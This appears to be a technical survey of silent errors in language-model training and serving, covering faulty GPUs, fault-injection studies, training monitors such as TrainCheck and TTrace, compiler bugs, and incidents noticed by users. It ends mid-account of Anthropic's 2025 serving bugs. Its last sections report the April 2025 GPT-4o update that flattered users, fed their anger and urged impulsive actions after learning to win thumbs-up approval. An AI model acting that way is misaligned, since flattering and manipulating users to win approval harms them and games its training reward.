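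*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance, so the two papers may share some cases. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects, and 40% emerged around a year after deployment. The defective GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

### Training the same model on a healthy and a faulty machine

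The effect of such chips on a model is hard to study, because operators normally repair or replace them once they fail a test. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both at the same time, with the same data and settings. A compiler fixed the order of all instructions, and the researchers confirmed that healthy machines then gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

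One wrong number changes everything computed from it, which makes it hard to tell new errors from the consequences of old ones. The researchers therefore studied three levels and corrected the faulty machine less often at each:

1. *Parts of a layer.* They compared the results of every attention and feed-forward calculation, the two main parts of a layer. They then overwrote the faulty machine's numbers with the healthy ones before the next calculation.
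2. *One training step.* They let the faulty machine finish the forward and backward passes, compared the gradients, and copied the healthy machine's weights to it after the update.
3. *A period of training.* They corrected nothing for 2,500 steps.

At the first level, three of the 15 machines made no errors at all, while the worst got 2.9% of the values in the forward attention calculation wrong. Errors tended to come in bursts, and on several machines some wrong values were off by more than 100 times the correct value. At the second level, the researchers measured the damage to the gradient as

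‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where g is the healthy gradient, g′ is the faulty one and ‖ ‖ is the norm. The highest ratio on any machine was 5.1%, and on 12 of the 15 it never reached 2%.

At the third level, the loss curves were almost identical, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One faulty machine made no errors until about step 450, and its weights then drifted from the healthy machine's about as fast as those of most other faulty machines. Ma and colleagues concluded that an error triggers the divergence, but that its speed depends mostly on how sensitive training is to small changes. They describe the models as converging to different optima (different low points of the loss), which goes a little beyond the evidence because the 2,500 steps covered only a fortieth of the planned learning-rate schedule. The experiment does show that the weights diverge early, without any visible sign in the loss.

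Different weights do not necessarily make a model less accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On reading-comprehension questions from the CosmosQA set, these models disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most about 6% of answers. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed more of the answers, 6.7%. On science questions, however, one faulty machine's model disagreed on 21.5% of answers, more than the 14.6% that changed after reshuffling.

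The exception was a machine on which the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA. The finished model got every test question wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Spikes earlier in training did little harm on other machines because the model had time to recover. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, in *IEEE Micro*, also used real faulty hardware and similarly found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was.

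Checking a machine's calculations more closely can also hide the fault. One machine produced wrong gradients at every step when the researchers compared only gradients, but very few errors when they compared every part of every layer. The extra comparisons left the chips less busy, and the defect apparently caused errors mainly under heavy load.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Researchers cannot choose when or where a real defect occurs, so those who want that control inject faults by deliberately changing numbers while healthy hardware is calculating. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions on one GPU while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights.

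The result depended mainly on which bit was flipped. Most language models train in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, seven for the digits and eight for the exponent, the power of two that sets the number's size. Flipping a sign or digit bit had no noticeable effect on the trained model. Flipping exponent bit j, counted from 0, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^j), which is 16 for bit 2, 65,536 for bit 4 and about 3 × 10³⁸ for bit 7. Flips in the highest exponent bits often produced NaN values.

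Errors in the forward pass mostly faded, but errors in the backward pass did more harm because they went directly into the weight updates. Gradient clipping limited the damage. However, if one corrupted value makes the gradient norm infinite, clipping multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by infinity, which is zero. On a large cluster, one faulty GPU could therefore waste a step's work by thousands of others, though the experiments did not test this.

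The monitor that Altenbernd and colleagues built raises an alarm if

ΔR > μ / (α √ΔG)

R is the typical size of the weight updates in the group of weights that is changing most, and ΔR is its change since the previous step. μ is the average of ΔR during the first part of training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. With the chosen α of 0.05, ΔR must exceed 20μ to trigger an alarm when the gradient norm rises by 1, but only 2μ when it rises by 100. The monitor also raises an alarm if the gradient norm is infinite or NaN. After an alarm, the program discards the step and computes it again.

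They tested this over 10,000 training steps with about one fault per 100 steps. Without the monitor, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. The smallest model's final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61, and the largest model's rose from 3.26 to 3.34. With the monitor, all three models ended at the same loss as without faults, and training took at most about 1% longer.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) compared faults in different parts of a layer. In the forward pass, the most persistent damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each token attends to the others. These errors barely changed the loss when they occurred. Errors elsewhere often caused large jumps in the loss that soon disappeared, so monitoring the loss would mostly have caught the less harmful errors.

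Their system, TrainSDC, therefore treats the parts differently:

1. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the two results.
2. For other faults in the forward pass, it checks how much each part of selected layers changes the overall size of the numbers, and compares this across GPUs.
3. In the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ and divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. A correct update stays the same, but a flipped bit is less likely to make a gradient explode.

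The third measure works because flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges a number, while flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks the number. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, has a 0 in exponent bit 4, so a flip there makes it 65,536 times too large. After multiplication by 2¹⁵, the same bit is 1, and a flip makes the gradient 65,536 times too small, which does little harm because only one gradient is lost. The scaling doesn't help with the highest exponent bit, which is 0 for every number smaller than 2.

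TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% on a Llama model with 1 billion weights and by 6.76% on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected training ended with a loss within 0.001 of the fault-free loss. The second check was much weaker when each fault changed only ten values. By itself, it caught 17 of 48 such faults in the Llama model and 7 of 48 in the Qwen model. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps.

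### How far injected faults resemble real ones

Real defects can produce errors as extreme as those in the experiments. On one defective GPU at ByteDance, a calculation that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ sometimes returned almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

The location of the errors is less realistic, because Altenbernd and colleagues altered only matrix multiplications. Only four of the 23 GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied first showed errors in general matrix multiplication. The others first showed them in operations such as attention, normalisation or the sorting of tokens. When the researchers examined the four more closely, all of them multiplied bfloat16 numbers correctly but failed in other number formats. Lei and colleagues did find GPUs that failed on bfloat16 products, so such faults exist, but they are only some of the faults that occur in GPUs.

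Injected faults also differ from real ones in timing. Altenbernd and colleagues injected about one fault per 100 steps, which they called a stress test, and Xia and colleagues injected 813 faults in 814 steps. Real incidents on a cluster are days apart, although a defective chip can make many errors during a single incident.

The most important difference is that researchers in both studies switched the injection off while the program repeated a step, so the second attempt was bound to be free of faults. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues found came from permanent defects, which recurred on the same GPU at intervals of seconds to days. Repeating a step on the same chip can still work if the defect rarely shows. In one test, they trained a small model 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. But when Zheng and colleagues repeated the suspicious calculations, some GPUs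 failed every time and others only once in 100 million attempts. The near-perfect recovery in the injection studies is therefore a best case.

Zheng and colleagues also compared monitors on real and injected faults:

| Method | Real faults detected | Injected faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or gradient norm | 25% | 16–17% |
| Limits on the optimiser's records | 50% | 33% |
| Repeating steps on other machines | 100% | 91% |
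| Comparing all intermediate numbers | 100% | 100% |

The methods rank in the same order on injected and real faults, which suggests that injected faults are useful for choosing between monitors. The percentages for real faults are probably too high, because the test included only GPUs already confirmed as defective.

### Stress tests

Operators traditionally check for faulty processors by taking a machine out of service, running demanding calculations with known answers and comparing the results. The cloud provider that supplied the machines for Ma and colleagues tests them at installation and whenever a customer returns them. Its tests include a small training run whose correct result it computed beforehand.

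Such tests catch many bad machines but miss defects that appear only with particular inputs. Zheng and colleagues found one GPU that multiplied correctly except when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. In their experience, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues reran the manufacturer's tests on eight machines that had corrupted training, and the tests caught two. ByteDance had previously reported a detection rate of about 70%, but these eight machines had passed strict testing before they entered service, so their defects were harder to detect.

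A faulty processor can also pass its tests and fail again later. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every test after a restart, but the corruption returned a month later. Testing more often would help, but a thorough test takes hours, and the machine can't train during that time.

### Repeating steps on other machines

Another approach is to repeat the calculation that looked suspicious, with the same data, on different hardware. SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, does this in several steps:

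1. Someone notices a symptom, such as a jump in the loss or an unexplained crash.
2. The system divides the cluster into two halves, which load the same checkpoint and train on the same batches.
3. Groups of GPUs that have done the same work compare fingerprints of the numbers they pass on. If two groups disagree and it is unclear which is wrong, a third copy on spare machines decides.
4. The system removes the suspect group, and the job resumes from a checkpoint.
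5. Later, the system compares every intermediate number in the suspect group with those from a healthy one. The first difference identifies the faulty GPU.

The two halves must add numbers in the same order, or rounding will make healthy machines produce different results. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of calculations and network messages throughout training, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Before the engineers could replay steps exactly, such faults were very confusing. In one case, they repeatedly restarted a run from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of ten runs, each time at a different step.

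SDCHunter repeats fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour. Its main weakness is that it relies on a visible symptom to start, and most of the incidents that Aegis found had none. A very rare error may also not reappear during the replay, so matching results from the two halves do not prove that every GPU is healthy.

Ma and colleagues suggested checking machines without waiting for a symptom. At each step, a spare machine would repeat the work of a different machine and compare the gradients. In a run with 1,000 machines, it would check each one once every 1,000 steps.

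### Checksums on matrix products

Repeating every calculation would double the cost of training. Matrix products, which take up most of the computing time, allow a much cheaper check. Take the matrices

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

whose product is AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The check has three steps:

1. Add up the columns of A, which gives [4, 6].
2. Multiply this row by B. The result is [4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8] = [62, 72].
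3. Add up the columns of the product. They must give the same numbers, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72.

If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 76 instead of 72, and the check fails. The same check on the rows gives 97 instead of 93 for the second row. Together, the two checks show which number is wrong and that it is 4 too high, so the program can correct it. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 4,096³ multiplications, while the column check takes only 4,096² and some additions.

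Two errors in the same column can cancel, for example if 22 becomes 18 and 50 becomes 54, but the row check would catch them. Neither check detects errors that were already in A before the multiplication.

Rounding weakens the check further. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can store only even numbers. Suppose a column of the product should contain 257 and 261, which add up to 518. The chip stores them as 256 and 260, which add up to 516. The totals differ by 2 although the hardware is healthy, so the check needs a tolerance of at least 2. If a fault then changes the stored 260 to 262, the column adds up to exactly 518, and the error passes even without a tolerance. In a column of 4,096 numbers of this size, rounding alone would typically shift the total by about 37, which could easily hide an error of 10.

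Ma and colleagues tried such a check on their faulty machines, using a standard formula for the tolerance. It raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two sets of sums exceeds

k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

Here k is the number of products added up for each entry, u is the relative rounding error of the number format, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ measure the size of the matrices. The theory behind the formula requires k × u to be at most 0.01. With k = 4,096, k × u is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16, and with bfloat16 the check raised false alarms on healthy machines. With 32-bit numbers, the check regularly detected errors on only one of the faulty machines. Errors on the other machines may have been too small or occurred outside the matrix products, or the check itself may have prevented them by lowering the load.

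GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep the running totals in 32 bits and round only the final result. Aegis reduces the rounding problem by computing its checksum from these totals before the rounding. In a test with injected errors about as large as the usual 32-bit rounding difference, this method caught 98% of them. A checksum of the rounded results caught none, and the errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for it to perform as well.

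After a checksum mismatch, Aegis saves the relevant row or column and repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It reports a fault only if the two results differ. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again for the backward pass, so Aegis also compares fingerprints of the two versions. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents and covers operations other than matrix products. The whole system slowed production training by 0.86% because Aegis computed checksums for only a sample of the matrix products.

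Aegis detected faults on all eight machines in the trial, while the manufacturer's tests caught two. It missed one more faulty GPU, which engineers found by other means, because the errors occurred in a part of the program that Aegis did not cover. It may have missed other faulty GPUs too, because both the fingerprints and the confirmation compare a GPU with itself. Lei and colleagues report that every fault they observed was intermittent, but a chip that always makes the same mistake could pass both comparisons. Aegis does have a separate warning for a GPU whose checksum differences are far larger than those of its peers. Of the 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs that engineers later confirmed as faulty.

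## Checking each training step against rules and reference runs (2025–2026)

Repeating a calculation can expose a chip that miscalculates but not a bug in the training program, because a healthy chip running the buggy program gives the same wrong result every time. In 2025, two research groups published tools that look for such bugs. TrainCheck tests each training step against rules inferred from healthy runs, and TTrace compares a step run on several GPUs with the same step run on one.

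Jiang and colleagues designed TrainCheck around their collection of 88 silent errors. The mistakes varied widely. Programs updated their own state wrongly, misused library functions, mishandled unusual inputs or relied on false assumptions. But in many cases, the program broke a simple rule soon after the fault took effect, even if the problem took days to appear in the loss.

### Five kinds of rule

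The loss fluctuates from step to step, so a rule about it needs a threshold, and any threshold causes some false alarms. TrainCheck instead uses relations inside the program that either hold exactly or do not. It has templates for five of them:

| Template | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Two values stay equal, even while both change | Copies of a weight on two GPUs |
| EventContain | One event happens during another | The optimiser's step changes the weights |
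| APISequence | Certain functions run in a fixed order | The program clears old gradients before it computes new ones |
| APIArg | An argument is the same, or different, in all calls of a function | Each process that loads data gets its own random seed |
| APIOutput | A function's result has certain properties | A layer's output is in the expected number format |

TrainCheck turns these templates into specific rules as follows:

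1. It records trusted runs, usually of the official examples that come with a library. Each call of a library function leaves a record, and so does each change to the model's weights or the optimiser.
2. It proposes candidate rules. If two kinds of value were ever equal, for example, it proposes that they always are.
3. It tests each candidate on all the records and sorts the cases into those that pass and those that fail.
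4. It looks for conditions that are true of all the passing cases and exclude all the failing ones. The rule will apply only under these conditions. If there are none, TrainCheck drops the candidate as a coincidence.
5. During a new run, it records only what the remaining rules need and tests them as the records arrive. When a run breaks a rule, it reports the rule together with the relevant records.

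The fourth step is the main difference from Daikon, which discards a candidate at the first violation.

Recording every weight in full would be as slow as saving a checkpoint at every step. TrainCheck therefore records only a hash of each *tensor*, the array of numbers that holds, for example, one layer's weights. A hash is a short number computed from all the values in the tensor. Comparing two hashes almost always shows correctly whether the tensors are equal, but not how far apart they are.

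### The rule that catches the BLOOM bug

In the BLOOM run, the optimiser clipped the gradients of unsplit layers only on the first GPU of each group, so copies of the LayerNorm weights drifted apart. Jiang and colleagues illustrate how TrainCheck finds the rule that this broke with three records from a healthy run:

| Record | Weights | GPU number | Hash | Split between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
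| A | LayerNorm weight | 0 | 411977 | no |
| B | LayerNorm weight | 1 | 411977 | no |
| C | Feed-forward bias | 1 | 650462 | yes |

Because A and B have the same hash, TrainCheck starts with the rule that all weights are equal. The pair A–B passes, but A–C and B–C fail, so the rule needs conditions. TrainCheck then lists how A and B are alike or different: they have the same name, neither is split, they are on different GPUs, and both are in GPU memory. It removes the last condition because it is also true of the failing pairs. The remaining rule is that unsplit weights with the same name must be equal on different GPUs.

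Both a layer's name and whether it is split matter in a full-sized model. Weights differ between two LayerNorm layers, even though neither is split, and between two parts of a split layer, even though they share a name.

In the full records, the proposed rule that weights are equal failed 38 times for each time it passed. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded it. TrainCheck can also handle a rule that applies in more than one situation, as this one does, because weights must also be equal across complete copies of the model. It sorts the passing cases into groups, finds conditions for each group and joins those conditions with "or".

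Jiang and colleagues inferred the rule from a model with 70 million weights on two GPUs, then applied it to a reproduction of the BLOOM bug. The faulty clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. Each step of the real run took about two minutes at full batch size, so with the same delay, TrainCheck would have detected the bug within minutes instead of the ten days it actually took.

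This works only if the trusted run is free of the bug. If that run had used BLOOM's optimiser, the LayerNorm copies would have become unequal after the second step, and the conditions above would not have separated passing cases from failing ones.

### Results on 20 real errors

To test TrainCheck, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors, six from their collection and 14 new ones. They also ran the corrected version of each program and counted an alarm only if it disappeared once the bug was fixed. TrainCheck detected 18 of the errors, all within one step of when the fault took effect. Its reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and pointed close to it in the other eight.

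Detectors that looked for spikes, bad trends and outliers in loss, accuracy and similar metrics found only two errors between them, both in runs where the model had stopped learning altogether. PyTea and NeuRI, two research tools that check tensor shapes, found one error, a bug that produced batches of the wrong size.

This is good evidence that TrainCheck finds errors that the loss does not show. It is weaker evidence about how often errors show up in the loss, since the researchers looked for silent ones. Framework bugs made up 62% of the test errors, compared with 32% of the larger collection, and official examples may provide better rules for checking frameworks than for checking a team's own code.

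TrainCheck missed two errors in Hugging Face's Transformers library. In one, the program miscalculated the total number of training steps and stopped early. Each step it took was correct. The wrong total was an ordinary Python number, which TrainCheck does not track because that would slow the program too much. In the other, a function damaged the model's data while saving a checkpoint. The damage did not affect training and was confined to the function's local variables, which TrainCheck does not record either.

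The researchers also report six new bugs, one in Hugging Face's Accelerate library and five in DeepSpeed. Users had already reported the symptoms on GitHub, but nobody knew the causes until TrainCheck helped to identify them. Not all the bugs were silent, as one caused an error message at startup and two made the program hang.

### False alarms, cost and scale

In the Accelerate bug, a user adapted a program to run on several GPUs, and the model stopped learning. The library had copied the weights into new variables, but the user had created the optimiser beforehand, so it was still updating the old ones. TrainCheck reported 100 violations. Of these, 52 were relevant, and all but one of the 52 indicated that the optimiser was not updating the model's weights. The other 48 were irrelevant. For instance, 26 were about missing ReLU functions, which the user's model was never meant to have. All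 the rules came from one small example program of a different type, so some of them described peculiarities of that program rather than general requirements.

Drawing the rules from more programs reduces this problem. On 63 tutorial programs without known bugs, the false-positive rate was below 5% when the rules came from two or three programs of the same kind, and below 2% when they came from five or six. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms, because the researchers collected 8,172 usable rules about PyTorch alone. If 1% of that many rules fired wrongly, an engineer would have about 80 false alarms to read. These tend to concern the same few functions, so they take less time to dismiss than 80 unrelated ones would.

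Rules also cover only behavior that appears in the examples. TrainCheck caught 91% of the errors it was able to detect, on average, when the examples were two earlier versions of the same program, and 76% when they were five general tutorials. One bug involved mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Only one of the 15 DeepSpeed tutorials trained such a model.

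Jiang and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than 2%, although it was at least 11% in four of their nine test programs. Each program checked only 100 randomly chosen rules. They suggest that logging in batches or in the background would reduce the slowdown.

The largest test machine had eight GPUs, so the tests do not show how TrainCheck would perform on a cluster. Comparing short hashes of the LayerNorm weights should add little overhead even on hundreds of GPUs, but checking thousands of other rules might produce far more data. Jiang and Huang (2026) presented TrainCheck to reliability engineers at the SREcon conference in March, in their talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*. Their abstract stresses the cost of silent failures on thousands of GPUs but gives no results from a run of that size.

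TrainCheck cannot detect some faults, regardless of how many GPUs are used. It interferes with PyTorch's compiler, so it cannot examine compiled code, and it cannot inspect components written in languages other than Python, such as fast attention kernels. It also cannot detect numbers growing dangerously large, because it stores only hashes.

Equality rules also miss errors that are the same on every GPU, such as the oversized DeepSeek-V4-Flash gradients described in *Plumbline*. Finding such a bug requires some way to know the correct value.

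### Comparing several GPUs with one

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) obtains that value from a reference run of a small version of the model on a single GPU. A single-GPU program is less likely to contain mistakes because it needs no code for splitting layers or exchanging gradients. TTrace then runs the distributed program with the same starting weights and data, and compares the two runs' intermediate results, gradients and updated weights after one training step.

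To do this, it has to find out which tensors belong together:

1. It gives each tensor a label made up of the training step, the batch, the type of tensor and the part of the model. GPUs that hold different layers may each start counting at 0, so TTrace converts their numbers. Suppose two GPUs take turns holding two layers each. The first GPU then holds layers 0, 1, 4 and 5, and what it calls layer 0 of its second pair is layer 4 of the model.
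2. It reassembles tensors that the program has split. The user writes a short description of how each one is split, and TTrace checks that no piece is missing and no two overlap.
3. It checks that copies agree. If two GPUs should hold the same gradient but do not, it reports a conflict before even looking at the reference run.

Because one early mistake can make every later result wrong, TTrace has a second mode that replaces the input to each part of the model with the same random numbers in both runs. Then only the part that contains the bug gives different results. The random numbers depend on the tensor's label, so all the GPUs can generate matching pieces without communicating.

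### Telling rounding from a bug

The two runs never match exactly, because they add numbers in different orders and round differently. TTrace measures the difference between a reference tensor A and its counterpart B as

‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖ ‖ is again the norm. The difficulty is to decide how much of this rounding can explain. Developers often allow a few percent, based on experience.

A natural starting point is *machine epsilon*, ε, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that a format can store. For bfloat16, ε is 1/128, or about 0.8%. But errors accumulate from layer to layer. If each layer adds an error of ε and multiplies the incoming error by at most C, the error after L layers is at most

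ε × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(L−1))

which is about L × ε if C is close to 1. For a model with 128 layers, this comes to 100%, so it is useless as a threshold. If C were 1.1, it would be about 15,500 times larger still. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that C is probably close to 1 in a transformer, the standard design for language models, but only when its weights still have their random starting values.

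TTrace measures the effect of rounding instead of relying on this bound. It runs the reference program a second time, with its inputs randomly changed by about ε, and bases each tensor's threshold on how much that tensor differs from the first run. If a layer's output changes by 1.5% between these runs, for example, a 1.2% difference in the distributed run is unremarkable, but a 40% difference suggests a bug.

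In tests with up to 128 layers, rounding caused differences of a small multiple of ε. In a correct program that split layers across GPUs, the differences were about as large as TTrace had estimated. The two bugs used for comparison caused differences of around 100ε, or almost 80%, so the exact threshold hardly matters for detecting them. A bug with an effect close to ε would be much harder to identify. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate across a range of healthy programs.

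### What TTrace found

The researchers tested TTrace on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training framework, and the related library TransformerEngine. It detected all 11 known silent bugs they reproduced, then found three new ones when they tried different ways of dividing a model. NVIDIA confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper.

In eight of the 14 bugs, the program calculated something wrongly, for example by scaling the loss by the wrong factor. In four, GPUs exchanged data with the wrong partners or in the wrong order, and in two they failed to exchange data at all. One of the new bugs resembled BLOOM's because the program did not synchronise LayerNorm weights when it split long texts between GPUs. Another made LayerNorm gradients wrong only when the program used two splitting methods together, so testing each method separately would have missed it.

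The paper also compares TTrace with watching the loss. In one bug, a program that split its table of word representations between GPUs looked up the wrong entries. The loss took about 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes on the reference GPU, to differ from the correct program's by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. Setting up TTrace took fewer than ten lines of code, not counting the descriptions of how the tensors are split.

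However, a one-step test can find only faults that take effect in that step. In Jiang and colleagues' reproduction of the BLOOM bug, the faulty clipping had no effect until the second step. A one-step TTrace test would probably have missed it, unless the tester had supplied large artificial gradients, which the tool allows. TTrace also tests a program before the main run, so it cannot replace a monitor that runs for months.

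### When both runs contain the fault

Comparing a distributed training run with a reference run detects only errors that make their results differ. If both runs call an attention kernel that calculates gradients wrongly, their results agree and the test passes. The test also passes if a programmer has chosen an unsuitable loss function for both.

A reference run on one GPU avoids many possible shared faults, but a large model does not fit on one. Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested smaller models and found that these still revealed many framework bugs. For larger models, they suggest a reference run that uses a few distributed techniques already tested or proved correct, such as assigning different layers to different GPUs and recomputing intermediate results to save memory. Three of the 14 bugs they list were in these two techniques, so a developer who trusted the techniques too early could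 build a fault into the reference run.

### Silent bugs in the compiler

Two runs can also easily share a compiler. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, turns a model into faster code while the program runs. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 2,542 GitHub reports about it from a two-year period and found 116 confirmed bugs that produced wrong outputs without an error message. One such bug prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

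These bugs are common among compiler faults. Over one year, PyTorch's developers marked 138 reports about the compiler as high priority, of which 57 concerned wrong outputs and 58 concerned crashes.

Of the errors in the collection, 38% arose when the compiler translated individual operations into lower-level code. Another 34% involved memory. For instance, when two variables refer to the same stored numbers, changing one should also change the other, but the compiler sometimes failed to preserve this link. Another 20% arose when the compiler misread the program's structure.

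In one example from the last group, a model stores the numbers 2 to 7 and returns the next one each time it runs. After compilation, six runs gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The compiler saves time by reusing code from earlier runs, and it did not detect that the position in the list had changed. Comparing the output with that of uncompiled code would reveal the bug, but only from the fifth run, so a one-step test would miss it. Comparing two compiled programs with the same fault would also miss it.

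TrainCheck caught one compiler bug, in which the weights stopped changing. That symptom is visible from outside the compiled code, but a slightly wrong value computed inside it may not break any rule.

Numerical bugs also make it hard to set a tolerance. In 13 of the 23 cases where the compiler generated faulty low-level code, that code magnified rounding errors or used the wrong precision. The compiled program still computes roughly the right formula, so whether a difference counts as a bug depends on how much precision the model needs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) similarly argues that correct behavior in libraries depends on the function and its inputs, so no single oracle can catch every silent bug.

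Developers test compilers with fuzzers, programs that automatically generate large numbers of test cases. According to Li and colleagues, five leading fuzzers together found only 33.8% of the bugs in their benchmark, and none of those in which the compiler had misread the program's structure. Most fuzzers compile and run each test program only once, so they would miss the counting example. The researchers used a language model to rewrite existing tests to include situations in which earlier bugs had occurred. The rewritten tests exposed 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

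### Checks and proofs before training

Some mistakes can be caught before training begins, without a reference run. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) combines 18 checks in a single call that needs only a model and one batch of data. Several are familiar, such as checking the starting loss and testing whether the model can memorise a small batch. Another checks that the optimiser holds all the weights it should update, which it did not in the Accelerate case.

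One less familiar check tests whether the examples in a batch influence each other. It replaces the first example with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for every example except the first stay the same. This exposed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the timm library, that neither the loss nor the accuracy would have revealed. The program matched some information from one image with parts of another, so a prediction depended on which other images were in the batch.

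Gwardys inserted bugs into 191 models that had not been used to develop the tool. The tool caught 78% of 2,561 bugs, compared with 48% for a monitor that checked 100 training steps for symptoms such as vanishing gradients, and 22% for the test of whether a model can memorise one batch. A complete check took about a second on a typical model.

With three different random seeds, 14 of the 191 healthy models failed at least one check. Eight of these failures reflected something true about the model, such as weights that the program never used. Five were false alarms, and one came from the test setup. One false alarm occurred because the GPU rounded an example slightly differently depending on the neighbouring examples. Gwardys made the tool repeat such comparisons at higher precision. This removed the false alarm, but three inserted bugs with effects about as small as the rounding differences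 no longer counted as failures.

Inserted bugs are easier for such a tool to catch than most real ones. Gwardys also examined the 18 errors that the TrainCheck researchers published, and judged that a test on a model and one batch could catch only three. The rest were in places such as the training loop, the data loading, the compiler or the communication between GPUs. The tool flagged both errors that Gwardys reproduced, though only with warnings. A team could reasonably run the tool whenever someone changes the model and still need TrainCheck once training starts.

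Tests before training check particular inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. TrainVerify, which Lu, Miao and colleagues presented in 2025, tries to prove that a plan for splitting a model across GPUs is mathematically equivalent to a description of the undivided model. Suppose a layer should compute x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, and two GPUs each compute one product. If the plan then adds the products, it matches the description for all values. If it omits the addition, the proof fails. A test would catch this mistake with most inputs, but not if x₂ were 0.

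*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) explains that TrainVerify handles large models by proving equivalence one stage at a time and reducing tensor sizes. The paper contrasts these proofs with comparisons of runs, which provide only empirical evidence.

Even if a proof shows that the plan is correct, the kernels and other software that carry it out can still contain bugs, as Jiang, Fu and colleagues point out. They considered a proof-based method for TTrace but rejected it because converting complex distributed programs into formulas was impractical, especially with custom GPU code. The proof also depends on the description used as the standard. If that description omits a layer, TrainVerify can still prove that a distributed model missing the same layer matches it.

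## Faults in deployed language models that users noticed first (2025–2026)

Few requests to a deployed language model have a single correct answer, so companies have tested new versions on benchmarks, had experienced staff try them and released them to a few users first. After launch, they have monitored response times and error rates. In three incidents between April 2025 and April 2026, these checks failed to catch a decline in quality, and the companies learned of the problem largely from users.

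### Flattery that passed the tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version became noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before launch:

1. *Offline evaluations* scored the model on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and chat.
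2. *Expert testers* talked to the model to judge how it behaved.
3. *Safety evaluations* tested mainly whether malicious users could get harmful help from it.
4. *A small A/B test* gave the new version to some users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it.

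The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it counted the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used for a new training reward. A model that had learned to win approval could do well on both the reward and the test. A larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may immediately give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer that encourages them to quit a job on impulse, and regret quitting only weeks later.

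### Three serving bugs at once

Anthropic's incident in August and September 2025 involved bugs rather than a deliberate change to the model. The company serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. To check for faults, it relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance figures, spot checks and releases to small groups.

From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts, of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later requests tended to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this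 period had at least one message misrouted.

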